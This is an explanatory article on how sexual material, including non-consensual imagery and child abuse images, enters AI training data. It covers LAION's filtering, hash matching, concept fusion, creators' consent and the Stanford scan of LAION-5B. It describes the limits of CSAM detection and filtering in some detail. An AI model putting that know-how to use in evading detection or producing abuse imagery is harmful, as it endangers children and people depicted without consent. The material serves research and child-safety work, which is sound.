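# Sexual content in AI training data: creator platforms, consent and child safety

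## How sexual material enters training data

Generative AI models, which produce text, images and video on request, learn from very large collections of existing material called training datasets, or corpora. Developers copy most of this material in bulk from the public web, which contains a great deal of sexual content, so a dataset will contain some too unless someone removes it. Some of this content is the lawful work of adult performers and writers. The rest includes pirated films, intimate images posted without the consent of the people in them, and records of child sexual abuse.

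Performers, film companies, child-protection charities, researchers and legislators have all taken up the issue of sexual material in AI training data. Much of what they argue about depends on where the files in a dataset came from, how many of them are sexual, and whether anyone checked the age and consent of the people shown.

### From a web page to a model

A photographer might put a nude portrait of an adult on a personal website. The page's code includes alt-text, a short description of the picture that screen readers use for blind visitors and that helps search engines index the page. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, copies the page. Many large datasets start from the crawls of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied public web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month.

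Someone then has to turn the crawl into a list of pictures with captions. The German non-profit LAION did this for LAION-5B, a widely used dataset in which researchers later found child abuse images. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), the group's software searched Common Crawl's files for image tags with alt-text and downloaded the pictures. It then discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, but the portrait passes both tests.

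About 50 billion pairs remained at this stage, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a case study of how such filters select data. LAION then applied its main filter, which used OpenAI's CLIP model. CLIP converts a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, or vectors, *a* and *b*. LAION's software computed their cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which rises as the vectors come to point the same way. CLIP's vectors do this when the caption fits the picture. The software removed low-scoring pairs, about 90% of the data, leaving roughly 5.85 billion, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Because the filter measures only how well the caption fits the picture, a nude with an accurate caption scores well.

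The result is a table of links. In LAION's earlier list of 400 million pictures, each row held the caption, the web address, a Creative Commons licence if there was one, the picture's dimensions, the similarity score and an NSFW ("not safe for work") tag, a label for explicit content. CLIP also supplied this tag. It marked less than 1% of the images, according to *LAION-400M* (2021), and LAION left users to remove them. That could still be millions of pictures, and the figure includes only those the automatic tagger detected. The table had no columns for the identity, age or consent of the people pictured.

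A developer training on such a list has to download each picture from its original address. If the photographer has already taken the portrait down, the developer can't download it, but copies that others made earlier remain. Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI says in Scientific American's *Your Personal Information Is Probably Being Used to Train Generative AI Models* that text scraped from a public site in 2018 likewise remains available, whether or not the post still exists.

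Most developers then filter again. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists seven stages, including an NSFW filter for sexual, violent and otherwise offensive content. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) puts NSFW exclusion among the first, basic filters on a pool of billions of images. Both are the developers' own accounts. Datasets also inherit material from one another. Safety filtering, removal of duplicates and other steps cut the open dataset MONET from 2.9 billion raw pairs to 103.8 million, but *MONET* (2026) names LAION among the sources that supplied most of the raw pool.

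If the portrait gets through all this, it is used in training. To train a diffusion model, the common type of image generator, software adds random noise to the picture and slightly adjusts a network so that it gets better at removing the noise, using the caption as a guide. After a great many such adjustments, the network can start from pure noise and a user's request and produce a new picture. The finished model contains numbers called weights, not stored pictures, though models sometimes reproduce training examples closely.

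Text enters training data more directly than images do, since there is no picture to download or match. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open text corpora drawn from Common Crawl. Trained annotators marked sites where explicit, illicit, pornographic or hateful content was clearly present. These sites supplied an estimated 0.8% of C4's tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.2% of RefinedWeb's and 1.8% of Dolma's. The margins of error are wider than the estimates, so the true share for Dolma could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 5%. The category also combines pornography with hate speech.

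The same audit covered two ways a website can refuse copying. Its owner can publish a file named robots.txt that tells crawlers to keep out, and can forbid copying in the terms of service. Across the three corpora, sites with a full robots.txt ban held about 1% of tokens in mid-2023 and 5 to 7% in April 2024. Terms of service restricted 45 to 55% of tokens in some way. The robots.txt file has no legal force, and Longpre and colleagues add that most automatic crawlers ignore the terms. Both are also set by whoever runs the site, so a woman whose former partner has posted her picture on a forum has no say over whether the forum refuses crawlers.

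### Other routes

Crawlers generally reach only what a visitor can see without logging in. This only partly keeps them out of subscription creator platforms, sites such as OnlyFans where people sell access to their own pictures, videos and messages. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Scientific American that some scrapers get past paywalls by hiding behind paid accounts. Any subscriber can also repost a picture on an open page. Training data also includes material that nobody meant to publish. One artist found a private diagnostic photograph of herself in LAION's database. Reporters at Ars Technica confirmed her account and found medical photographs of thousands of other people there.

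Companies also train AI on data from their own platforms. Meta has said that it trained its AI partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and X uses its users' posts in the same way. If a platform permits adult posts, they can enter the training data without a web crawl.

Other developers pay for images. The JoyAI-Image team drew partly on professional photography platforms. In its 2024 report on the risks of synthetic content, NIST, the US standards agency, mentions licensed stock images and public-domain work as a way to keep abuse material out of training data. It adds that this may be expensive and may not yield enough data for the larger image models.

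Sexual material can also enter training data through pirated compilations and file-sharing networks, where users copy whole films or books from one another's computers. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that Meta had trained a language model partly on Books3, a set of more than 170,000 books that included pirated copies. The adult film company Strike 3 Holdings has accused Meta in court of taking its films through file sharing.

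Researchers and hobbyists also assemble collections, often small ones for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen examples. Large crawls contain sexual material mostly because of their scale, but some of these small collections are assembled specifically for it. NIST describes freely available tools, including websites for building image generators, that their makers commonly train on intimate images of people who did not consent.

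### Four kinds of material

A single phrase such as "pornography in the training data" can cover four quite different things.

The first kind is lawful adult work, in which everyone shown is an adult who agreed to both the making and the publication of the material. It is legal where the law permits pornography, but whether consent to publication extends to training remains an open question. NIST notes that consent may apply in one setting but not another. For example, a person might allow their picture to be used to generate a new image but object to anyone sharing that image.

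Adult films are sometimes copied to pirate sites without permission. The copying wrongs whoever owns the rights or sells access, usually by infringing copyright, and also performers who lose income and control over who sees them. How far copyright law allows training on such copies is still disputed.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. It wrongs that person, regardless of who holds the copyright. Sharing such images, or threatening to, is an offence in the UK. *Statement* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes profound psychological and professional harm, made worse by the fear that a picture will resurface. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) includes explicit deepfakes among these images.

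Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images or video of a person under 18. A child cannot consent to it, and each viewing harms the victim again. It also differs from other sexual material because possessing the file is itself a crime in most countries. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) summarise the US rules in *Position*. Reporting hotlines and law enforcement may handle CSAM, AI developers may do so only in narrow cases, and the public may not. A developer who downloads files from billions of links without viewing them may possess CSAM without knowing it.

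An image can move between these categories, or turn out to belong to a different one, while the image itself stays the same, because age and consent are facts that it may not show. NIST notes that consent is not usually decipherable from an image, and age can be nearly as hard to determine. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose staff assess suspected abuse images, examined more than 600,000 images and videos from a UK police database in 2025. According to IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, a significant proportion were not classified as criminal, in some cases because the assessors could not be certain that the person was a child. Those assessors were trained and had police intelligence available. An NSFW classifier, a model that scores how likely an image or text is to be sexual, has much less information and may give all four kinds the same score.

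### Hash matching

The standard approach for CSAM is hash matching. Once a person has judged an image to be CSAM, computers can recognise the file by comparing its digital fingerprint, called a hash, with a list of hashes of known abuse images.

An assessor at the IWF views and grades each image, and software then computes its hash, a short string of letters and numbers. The charity shares the hashes but not the images. A developer can run the same computation on every file in a corpus and check the results against the list, which identifies matching images without anyone having to open them. The developer can then exclude those files and report them, in the United States to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

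An exact, or cryptographic, hash changes completely if anything in the file changes, even a single pixel. A match is therefore very reliable, but exact hashing misses resized or recompressed copies, and resized copies are common on the web.

A perceptual hash tolerates such changes. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) works through a simplified case:

1. The software turns the picture grey and shrinks it.
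2. It divides the picture into a grid of five by five squares and averages the brightness within each.
3. It writes 1 for a square brighter than the average of all the squares, and 0 for the others.
4. It strings the 25 digits together, in this example as 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

The software compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their digits differ. Suppose a recompressed copy has the hash 01000 01010 01110 01111 11011. One of the 25 digits has changed, so the copy matches if the operator accepts up to two differences. In general, a file *x* matches a database *D* if some hash *h′* in *D* satisfies *d*(*h*(*x*), *h′*) ≤ *ε*, where *d* is the distance between two hashes and *ε* is the threshold. Working systems use finer measures. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed the best-known system, PhotoDNA, in 2009, and Meta released another, PDQ, as open source in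 2019.

A looser matching threshold catches more altered copies than a stricter one, but it also flags more harmless files (false positives), because two dissimilar pictures can happen to share a hash. Ofcom also points out that outsiders can hardly check a hash list for mistakes, since the law may forbid them to hold the pictures behind it.

Many dataset builders already compute perceptual hashes for other purposes. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), for example, describes hashing every image to remove duplicates. Checking for CSAM would probably require a second hash, because different hash functions give different results, but the computation is similar. Getting the hashes of known CSAM to compare against is harder. AI companies can obtain them through bodies such as NCMEC, but the general public, including most hobbyists, cannot.

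The main limit of hash matching, whatever the threshold, is that it finds a picture only if somebody has already found it, assessed it and put it on a list. Thorn, a US non-profit that builds child-safety tools, says this of its own product in *How Safer's detection technology stops the spread of CSAM* (2020) and offers a classifier for unseen images. A perceptual hash compares whole pictures and does not recognise people or acts, so a second photograph from the same occasion, taken from another angle, will normally not match the first. By the end of 2025 the British list held 3,224,085 hashes, including 317,101 that the charity had added that year, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. Because the list grows, a corpus that produced no matches in 2024 could produce some in 2026 even if its files had not changed. A clean scan therefore shows only that a corpus holds no listed images the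 system could recognise, and the corpus may still contain other CSAM.

Hash lists for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) depend on victims, who cannot report a picture they don't know is circulating. StopNCII, a shared hash database, relies on people to supply hashes of their own intimate images. In May 2026, Ofcom recommended that certain sites and apps use hash matching against this kind of abuse.

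### Why removing CSAM does not settle the matter

Even if the checks worked perfectly and a corpus held no abuse images, a model trained on it might still be able to produce them. Image generators do not need an example of every combination they draw. A model that has learned "teapot" and "moss" can usually draw a teapot made of moss. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, split the US legal definition of CSAM into two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model learns the first from family photographs and the second from adult pornography. NIST calls the ability to combine them compositional generation, and Kale and colleagues call it concept fusion.

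Researchers in the United States cannot lawfully test this directly, because generating CSAM is a crime there, so they use harmless stand-ins. Kale and colleagues trained diffusion models on photographs of people with blonde hair and photographs of people wearing eyeglasses, but none of people with both. Once the models had enough training data, they could generate images of blonde people wearing eyeglasses.

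Creţu and colleagues asked whether such combinations could be prevented by concept filtering, which removes every training example of a chosen concept, in this case children. They compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in captioned images. The best found 94% of them, which would leave millions undetected in a dataset of billions. They then trained models from scratch on filtered data and measured how many attempts a user would need to produce a "child wearing glasses", their stand-in for CSAM. Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, filtering gives weak protection when each takes seconds, because a user can try many times. At most 12 prompts were enough to get the picture with high probability, though the children in these pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Filtering also made the models worse at depicting a "playground", and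 prompts for "woman" or "mother" tended to produce younger women.

Glasses are a small addition to a face, so a model that adds them easily may not combine other concepts as readily. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, treats when and how models combine concepts as an open question. The experiments make the danger credible, but its size is unknown. On that basis, Thorn advises developers, especially those who release their models openly, to keep images, video and audio recordings of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content.

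In practice this means removing one of the two concepts, and neither has a clear boundary. NIST gives the example of a toddler in a bathing suit, and Kale and colleagues give the example of children's medical images. Removing all images of people avoids the problem, but in an earlier experiment the resulting model could not draw people at all. Adults face a similar risk. A model trained on pornography may produce sexual images of a real person even if that person appears only fully clothed in its training data, so deleting all NCII from the data would not rule out new NCII.

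### Why a developer might keep lawful sexual content

Many developers of image generators say they try to remove all sexual material from their training data, but this has drawbacks. Sex education, much of medicine, including breast examination, and a large part of the history of art involve naked bodies. Adult fiction is a lawful genre with many writers and readers. Moderation classifiers also have to be trained on explicit images to recognise them. According to NIST, broad filters also remove harmless material and can lower a model's quality on unrelated tasks. Thorn warns that careless definitions of pornography can worsen discrimination against groups who already suffer it.

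The arguments against including sexual material are the combination problem, the near impossibility of checking age and consent across billions of files, and the risk of lawsuits. Such material also affects ordinary users. The data journalist Meredith Broussard told Scientific American that image generators tend to sexualise women because there is so much pornography online. The balance of these arguments may differ between products. Thorn's advice to separate children from adult content concerns images, video and audio, so a company could follow it in an image generator and still keep erotic novels in a language model's training data.

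## Subscription creators and adult performers

Many people who make lawful sexual material sell it themselves through subscription platforms such as OnlyFans. Paywalls keep most crawlers out, so creators' paid work usually gets into a training dataset only after someone has copied it off the platform.

### How paywalled work leaves a platform

A subscriber or a scraper with a paid account saves the files and posts copies on an open site. Other users repost them, often cropped or with a new caption, so the same picture may end up at many web addresses. A crawler, or someone building a small collection by hand, can download it from any of them.

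On the creator's own page, a picture is linked to an account, a price and a set of terms, and the platform holds documents about the account's owner. A reposted file has none of this. It is also pirated work and arguably non-consensual intimate imagery, both described earlier, because the creator agreed to show the picture only to subscribers.

Creators often learn of a leak late and by chance. The journalist Ana Ornelas, who also works for the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, interviewed several sex workers for AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* (2026). One, a British woman whom Ornelas calls Laura, had heard that her pictures might have leaked from members-only sites. When she searched for them, she found a fabricated picture of herself kissing a celebrity. Whoever made it may have used the leaked files, but this is only a guess.

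The best indication of the scale of copying comes from Takedown Piracy, a company that sells copyright enforcement to adult creators. Its chief operating officer, Reba Rocket, told Jessica Klein for *The shock of seeing your body used in deepfake porn* (MIT Technology Review, May 2026) that the company has made digital fingerprints of more than half a billion videos and has had 130 million copyrighted videos removed from Google alone. These are the company's own figures, and they do not separate subscription work from studio films.

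### How much of it is in training data

No published audit appears to measure what share of any named corpus came from subscription platforms. The usual method is to count a dataset's entries by website. Even an accurate count could miss nearly all the leaked work, because a creator's picture that a subscriber had reposted on a forum would count towards the forum. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way*, a study of LAION-5B, counts nearly 155 million image-caption pairs from Pinterest, 140 million from Shopify and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing PowerPoint presentations. All three are open sites, and a paywalled platform would probably come out near zero on the same count.

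An auditor could get closer by comparing a dataset with fingerprints of creators' originals, much as hash matching finds known abuse images. Rocket says her company's fingerprints still match after a pirate alters a video or replaces the performer's face. It is unclear whether they would also match a single frame in an image dataset, and the comparison would cover only the creators who took part.

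The remaining evidence is indirect. Crawlers certainly reached open adult sites. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, popular adult video sites were among the sources of the abuse images in LAION-5B. Users upload material from many places to such sites, so the crawl may well have also picked up leaked subscription work there.

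Some makers of smaller, specialised models have said that they used performers' images. DeepNude, an early nudify tool (software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude), appeared in 2019. Its anonymous programmer trained it on thousands of pictures of naked women. According to Slashdot's *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*, the programmer said it worked only on women because nude images of them were easy to find in online porn.

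A few years later, 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* examined CivitAI, a site where hobbyists share image models. The maker of one model, downloaded more than 75,000 times, wrote that they had trained it on public images from Reddit. Another maker used only still frames from videos of professional adult actresses for a model downloaded about 64,500 times. Sex workers whose pictures had been used in such models told 404 Media that they were terrified of the effect on their lives.

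The evidence is weaker for the nudify tools now on sale. Klein writes that they almost certainly draw on online pornography. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told her that the tools are "a black box" but that this is a reasonable assumption because adult content is everywhere online. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT who researches deepfakes, added that pornographic datasets are not at all hard to find.

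The developers of some sexual image generators have confirmed that they trained them on performers' images. Large web datasets probably also contain some leaked subscription work, but nobody knows how much, and no named developer of a large model has admitted to collecting it on purpose.

### The Czech Casting images

The history of one early dataset is better documented because police were investigating the company that produced many of its pictures. Around 2020 and 2021, makers of deepfake pornography were sharing a collection of nude images of women. Some came from Czech Casting, a Prague producer of films showing supposed auditions, and the rest included stills from other pornographic sites. Harriet Piercy described the collection in *AI-generated porn uses pictures of real sexual abuse for its deepfakes*, drawing on reporting by Vice.

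Its users trained generative adversarial networks, the leading type of image generator at the time. One network produces pictures while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing. After enough rounds, the first network could produce a photorealistic nude of a woman who did not exist. The well-known website This Person Does Not Exist used the same method to show visitors an invented face each time they refreshed the page.

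Czech police had by then accused the producer of human trafficking and, according to Piercy, rape. The investigation has since led to a 629-page indictment. According to Brno Daily's *Nine Charged With Sex Trafficking In ‘Czech Casting’ Pornography Case*, police charged nine people in 2020, held six of them in custody for a time, and seized computers and documents. The accused include organisers, photographers, camera operators, actors, and people who handled money and contracts. They are charged with human trafficking, which carries a sentence of up to 12 years. Reports of the indictment do not mention a rape charge.

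Prosecutors allege that between 2016 and 2019 the group advertised modelling work to women over 18 to recruit them for pornography. At the casting, organisers allegedly pretended that time was short and that the contracts did not matter much, and increased the pressure until the women gave in. The indictment covers 18 women. *Czech porn studio staff stand trial over alleged trafficking of women* (Ormiston, 2026) reports that investigators believe the true number is in the hundreds, and that many of the women later needed medical or psychological treatment. The defendants deny the charges and say the women consented to the filming and signed contracts that clearly described what the videos would contain.

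No court has decided between these accounts. The Czech news site Novinky reported in *Kauza porna místo modelingu se neuvěřitelně vleče, soud řešil stížnosti obviněných* that the trial still had no date in October 2026, more than six years after the police raid, and that police were still investigating another branch of the case. Novinky wrote in the headline of its July article, *Porno kauza, kterou Česko nepamatuje*, that most of the victims have given up on justice.

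Someone collecting the pictures in 2019 would have found a commercial website, adult women and, if they had asked, a signed contract for each woman. Watching the films more closely might not have revealed a problem. Women who testified said that the producers had edited the videos to make them appear willing, according to the anti-pornography campaign group Fight the New Drug. If the prosecutors are right, the women never freely gave the consent that the contracts and pictures appeared to show.

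People who defended the use of such images argued that a generator anonymises them, since nobody in the output is real. Honza Červenka, a lawyer who specialises in cases of intimate images shared without consent, told Vice that this was a red herring and that the practice victimised the women again. The argument has some force, because a stranger can't recognise any of the women from a generated nude. But users also shared the dataset's original pictures with one another, with the women's faces and bodies intact. An acquittal would not settle that complaint, because the trial concerns how the women came to be filmed, and the dataset's makers used the pictures for their own purpose.

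### Four separate permissions

The Czech case depends on consent to being filmed, but being shown to subscribers, being used for training and having one's likeness generated each require separate consent. A woman who agrees to be filmed can still refuse to let anyone publish the film, or allow it only on her own subscription page. If she lets subscribers watch it, she has not agreed to let a developer train a model on it. And a woman who accepts that her films will help train a general image generator may still object to software that produces new scenes with her face and body.

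Nobody could have asked the last two questions when older work was made. One woman, whom Klein calls Jennifer, made pornographic videos in her early twenties and later became a psychotherapist. In 2023 she ran a new portrait through a facial recognition program to see whether it would lead to her old films. It found some of them, as well as a video showing her body with another woman's face. She recognised the garish background from a scene she had shot around 2013. The program had matched what was left of her own features, such as her cheekbones and the shape of her chin. She describes the risks from AI as "retroactively placed" on people who agreed to something else, and says she would probably not have made the films had she known.

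Jennifer's video was a face swap, in which a real body stays visible under someone else's face. Corey Silverstein, a lawyer for the adult industry, told Klein that recognisable bodies are becoming rarer, because people now use generated bodies or edit out birthmarks and other identifying marks. Models that generate bodies still learn from performers' films how bodies look and move. The wrong, if there is one, now concerns the second permission less and the third more, and it is much harder to see.

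Researchers disagree about how to describe it. In *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) argue that a sexual image is harmful when it lacks consent, whether or not the image is real. On their account, authentic pornography made by consenting adults is acceptable, as is a nude that someone generates of herself as art, while a leaked private photograph and a deepfake are both harmful. The harm comes from using a person's likeness in ways that the person did not accept. This account fits Jennifer's video well but fits training less well, because a performer who has become one of millions of examples may leave no recognisable likeness in the output.

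In *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (2025), Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues argue that the problem begins earlier, when researchers collect the images. They reviewed 153 computer science papers that used real nude images, typically to build nudity detectors, and found none that discussed whether the people shown had consented. They consider scraping such an image nonconsensual even if the person shown posted it willingly, because she did not know about the new use. Casper similarly told Klein that using ten-year-old pornography in ways its performers could not reasonably have foreseen is "kind of … nonconsensual", even if courts decide that it is legal.

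This second view better explains performers' objections. It would also make training on much non-pornographic material wrong, since hardly anyone who put a holiday photograph online in 2013 expected it to train an image generator. Those who hold this view can reply that expectations matter more where exposure does more harm. A performer who kept her work behind a paywall also set clearer limits on its use than someone who posted a holiday photograph.

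Developers can easily mistake the copyright owner's permission for the consent of the person pictured. In the same early period, a start-up called These Nudes Do Not Exist offered generated nudes for a dollar each and made them from photographs in the public domain, according to Ginny Woo of the Daily Dot. Copyright does not restrict the copying of such photographs, but the women in them may not have agreed to anything.

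### One body among millions

Defenders of training on web data often point out that any one person contributes very little. A performer with 1,000 pictures in LAION-5B would account for about one in 5.85 million of its image-text pairs, and a model trained without her would be almost the same. AlgorithmWatch's description of nudify tools as "remixing existing photos of nude bodies" fits the old montages better than a modern generator. It is usually impossible to trace a generated body to a particular person.

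The small share that any one performer contributed is a good answer to a performer who claims that a particular generated image is of her. It also makes payment difficult, because a fee in proportion to her contribution would be almost nothing. But it does not help a developer who never had permission to copy the pictures. If a small enough share excused the copying, a developer who took everyone's work would owe nothing to anyone, and would be in a better position than one who took the work of ten people.

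Performers' main economic complaint is about harm to them as a group. Klein reports that they fear models trained on their combined work will produce pornography that replaces it. A generator can compete seriously with performers in general even if no single performer's work made a noticeable difference to it. It also need not refuse the kinds of work that performers turn down. Rocket recalled one maker of AI pornography boasting that "AI girls will do whatever you want".

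Each performer also makes up a much larger share of a small collection. Qiwei and colleagues note that common techniques for adapting an open image model can capture a specific person from a few reference photographs, in which case the whole dataset is of one performer. The CivitAI model made from stills of professional actresses and the Czech Casting collection fall between single-person and web-scale datasets. In the Czech Casting collection, one producer's films made up a large enough share for people to name the producer. The dilution argument is therefore reasonable for web-scale training but weak for many of the models that people build specifically to make pornography.

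### What the terms and contracts allow

Another objection is that creators have already agreed to training. Anyone who opens an account accepts terms of service that normally license the platform to store, copy and display their uploads. If the terms are broad enough, the platform itself may be entitled to train on the material, as Meta and X do with their users' posts.

The creator grants this sort of licence to the platform, so it does not cover a subscriber who leaks a video or a crawler that collects the leaked copy elsewhere. Developers who train on scraped material must rely on copyright exceptions, such as fair use in the United States, whose application to training is still disputed. The terms also bind only the person who accepted them. If two people appear in a video and one owns the account, the other may never have seen the terms.

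Studio performers are in a weaker position. Silverstein told Klein that contracts from before generative AI might let the publisher do anything with the content, using any existing or future technology. Producers wrote such clauses with changes like the move from VHS to DVD in mind, which put the same film in a new format, whereas training uses the film to make new ones. A court could read the clauses literally and find that they cover training, or it could hold that nobody had agreed to it. Either way, a performer who signed over the rights often can't bring a copyright claim herself, while a studio that owns its films can, as Strike 3 Holdings has done against Meta.

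In a new contract, a performer can ask for a clause that forbids the studio or platform to train on her work, license it for training or generate her likeness, or she can negotiate a price for each of these uses. Such a clause would stop a publisher from quietly selling its archive to an AI company, but it would not bind a subscriber who leaks a video, because subscribers don't sign the contract. To enforce it against a publisher, she would have to prove that training took place, which is difficult because, as Farid says of the models, outsiders can't see inside them.

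### Selling a likeness

Some performers license an AI version of themselves before somebody else makes one. They sign with a company that hosts a digital double, often called an AI twin, and fans pay to chat with it. One reason is the income, but several performers told Klein they also wanted their ownership of the likeness set out in a contract.

Performers have reason to worry about AI copies of themselves. One long-established performer told Klein about a fan who cried because she did not know him. He had sent $20,000 to a scammer using an AI-generated version of her, and she later learned of other men who had lost money in the same way. Some of the men blamed her. Another performer, who refuses to do certain kinds of scenes, assumes that deepfakes already show her in them and fears that viewers will watch those instead of subscribing.

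Kiki Daire signed with a site named Spicey AI. In September 2025 she told Klein that the contract meant she owned her AI likeness and gave her "a leg to stand on" against anyone else who made one. The site closed several months later, and Klein thinks the contract is unlikely to still hold. That may depend on its wording, since a clause that only confirms Daire's ownership of her likeness would not necessarily end when the company closed. But she no longer has a business partner with an interest in defending that ownership.

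Rachael Cavalli, who signed with a similar site, said she does not have time to search for every company that has used her image. A licence gives her a claim against copies she knows about, but she still has to find them herself. The licence is also hard to enforce, because a generated body without distinctive marks may not legally count as hers. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Klein that US privacy law offers little help when nobody can tell whose body an image shows.

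The idea of paying people for training images is older than the AI twin. *Large image datasets* (2020), an early critique of scraped image collections, proposed replacing pictures of people who had not consented with ones that photographers took with consent and for a fee. It also warned that only wealthy organisations might be able to afford such datasets, and that most of the people who agreed to pose might be poor. The second concern is more serious for nude images, because the fee would have to persuade people to accept a lasting risk of exposure. For research, Cintaqia and colleagues suggest a trust that holds sexual images people have donated for that purpose. The people shown would help run it, and their consent would be ongoing, so they could presumably withdraw it. Withdrawal would be difficult to honour once a model has been trained on a picture, because deleting the picture from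 the trust does not remove its effect on the model.

### Why an age check does not travel with the file

Subscription platforms ask prospective creators for identity documents, and many compare the document with a live photograph. US law also requires producers of pornography to keep proof of performers' ages. For much lawful adult material, therefore, someone holds a record that the person shown was an adult.

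The age-verification record is tied to the account, and a copied picture contains no trace of it. A developer who finds the picture on a forum cannot tell which account it came from, and could not demand the age documents even if it knew. The developer can judge age only by the person's appearance, and even the IWF's trained assessors cannot always tell that way whether someone is under 18.

Checking the account holder's identity also proves little about the other people in the videos, because an adult with a valid passport can pass the check and then upload pictures of someone else. In investigations published in 2024, Reuters used US police and court records to find more than 120 people who had complained to police that sexual images of them were on OnlyFans without their consent. It also found 30 complaints between December 2019 and June 2024 about child sexual abuse material on the site,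 involving more than 200 images and videos.

OnlyFans says it verifies the age and identity of all its creators, reviews what they post, and removes suspected child abuse material and reports it to NCMEC. Most of what Reuters counted were complaints, not findings of guilt, and the site has millions of creator accounts. But the records could include only cases in which someone had noticed the images and gone to the police, and images behind a paywall are less likely to be noticed. The figures are not enough to calculate a failure rate, but they show that a developer could not treat every file from a platform with age checks as safe, even if it received the files directly.

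One apparent remedy is to attach proof of age and consent to the image itself. The technology partly exists. Qiwei and colleagues describe provenance standards that bind a digital signature to a hash of an image, together with statements about where it came from. A platform could in principle add a signed statement that it had checked the ages of everyone shown and that they did or did not permit training, without revealing their names. Keeping the names private is essential. Sex workers told AlgorithmWatch that even the identification platforms demand before removing a fake can expose them, and Ornelas describes a sex worker whose former partner outed them to their family and whose address became public.

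Such a statement would help an honest developer who bought files from a platform. It would be much less useful for a web crawl, because anyone reposting a picture can strip the attached data, and a file without a statement might be a leaked video, a private photograph or an abuse image. A developer could refuse every sexual image that lacked a statement, but at present that would exclude practically all of them. The developer would also still need a way to recognise which images in a corpus of billions were sexual.

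## LAION-5B and the images of child abuse found in it

Outsiders probably know more about the illegal images in LAION-5B than about those in any other large image dataset, mainly because LAION published it for anyone to inspect. The dataset contained 5.85 billion captioned links to pictures, not the pictures themselves. About 2.32 billion of the captions were in English and 2.26 billion were in more than 100 other languages. LAION's software could not identify the language of the rest.

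### Who made it and who used it

LAION released the dataset in 2022 with researchers from several universities, including Berkeley and the technical universities of Darmstadt and Munich. Volunteers lent their computers for the crawl, and Stability AI and Hugging Face gave money. OpenAI and other companies had trained their image models on private collections that nobody else could study, and LAION wanted to give researchers an open alternative. *LAION-5B* recommends the dataset for academic research only and advises against using it in products without careful checks.

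Companies used LAION-5B in products anyway. The best known is Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of the dataset, whose weights anyone can download. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* also names Midjourney. Google trained the first version of its Imagen generator partly on LAION-400M, LAION-5B's smaller predecessor, but never released that version. A Google spokesperson told 404 Media that no later version used LAION's data.

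LAION's classifier tagged about 3% of the pictures in LAION-5B, some 175 million, as NSFW. LAION left these in for users to filter out, but it tried to remove illegal pictures by using CLIP to look for content that matched a set of keywords.

### A warning in 2021

Researchers had found serious problems in LAION-400M before LAION-5B appeared. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M within weeks of its release. When they typed ordinary words such as "aunty" into its search tool, they got pornography back, including depictions of rape.

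The search tool might have been at fault, so they also checked the captions and web addresses directly. Of 16,766 entries with "nun" in the caption, 2,761 also contained a word from a short list of sexual terms. LAION's automatic tagger marked only 273 of those as NSFW. The list included "hot", which a simple text search also finds inside "photo", so some of these entries were probably harmless. But the tagger missed so many that the official figure of less than 1% NSFW was hard to trust.

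Birhane and colleagues did not scan for CSAM, but they warned that crawled datasets capture illegal images, including images of sexual abuse, and that a large model can memorise a picture that appears only once in its training data. They also contrasted LAION's estimate that it could add a billion entries for $5,000 with the demands of careful filtering, which needs many specialised tools and exposes the people who check the results to distressing pictures.

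LAION's engineers also knew of the risk. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a 2021 chat in which the lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote that the group had tried to remove such material but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

### How the Stanford study worked

David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began the first systematic search of LAION-5B for images of child abuse in September 2023. The AI researcher Alex Champandard had told him of an entry whose caption appeared to describe child exploitation. Champandard had also noticed that someone reported a suspicious entry in August 2022 and that one of the dataset's engineers did not reply until March 2023, when the link was already dead.

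Thiel explained his method in an interview that Hendrix (2023) published as *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. He used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service, which, as he recalled, accepted five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking all of LAION-5B would have taken about 37 years, so he started with the entries most likely to be illegal, judging by their captions and the NSFW scores LAION had attached.

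His team sent only the pictures' web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched and checked each picture, so the researchers neither saw nor stored the files. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the first segment of the multilingual part produced 27 matches.

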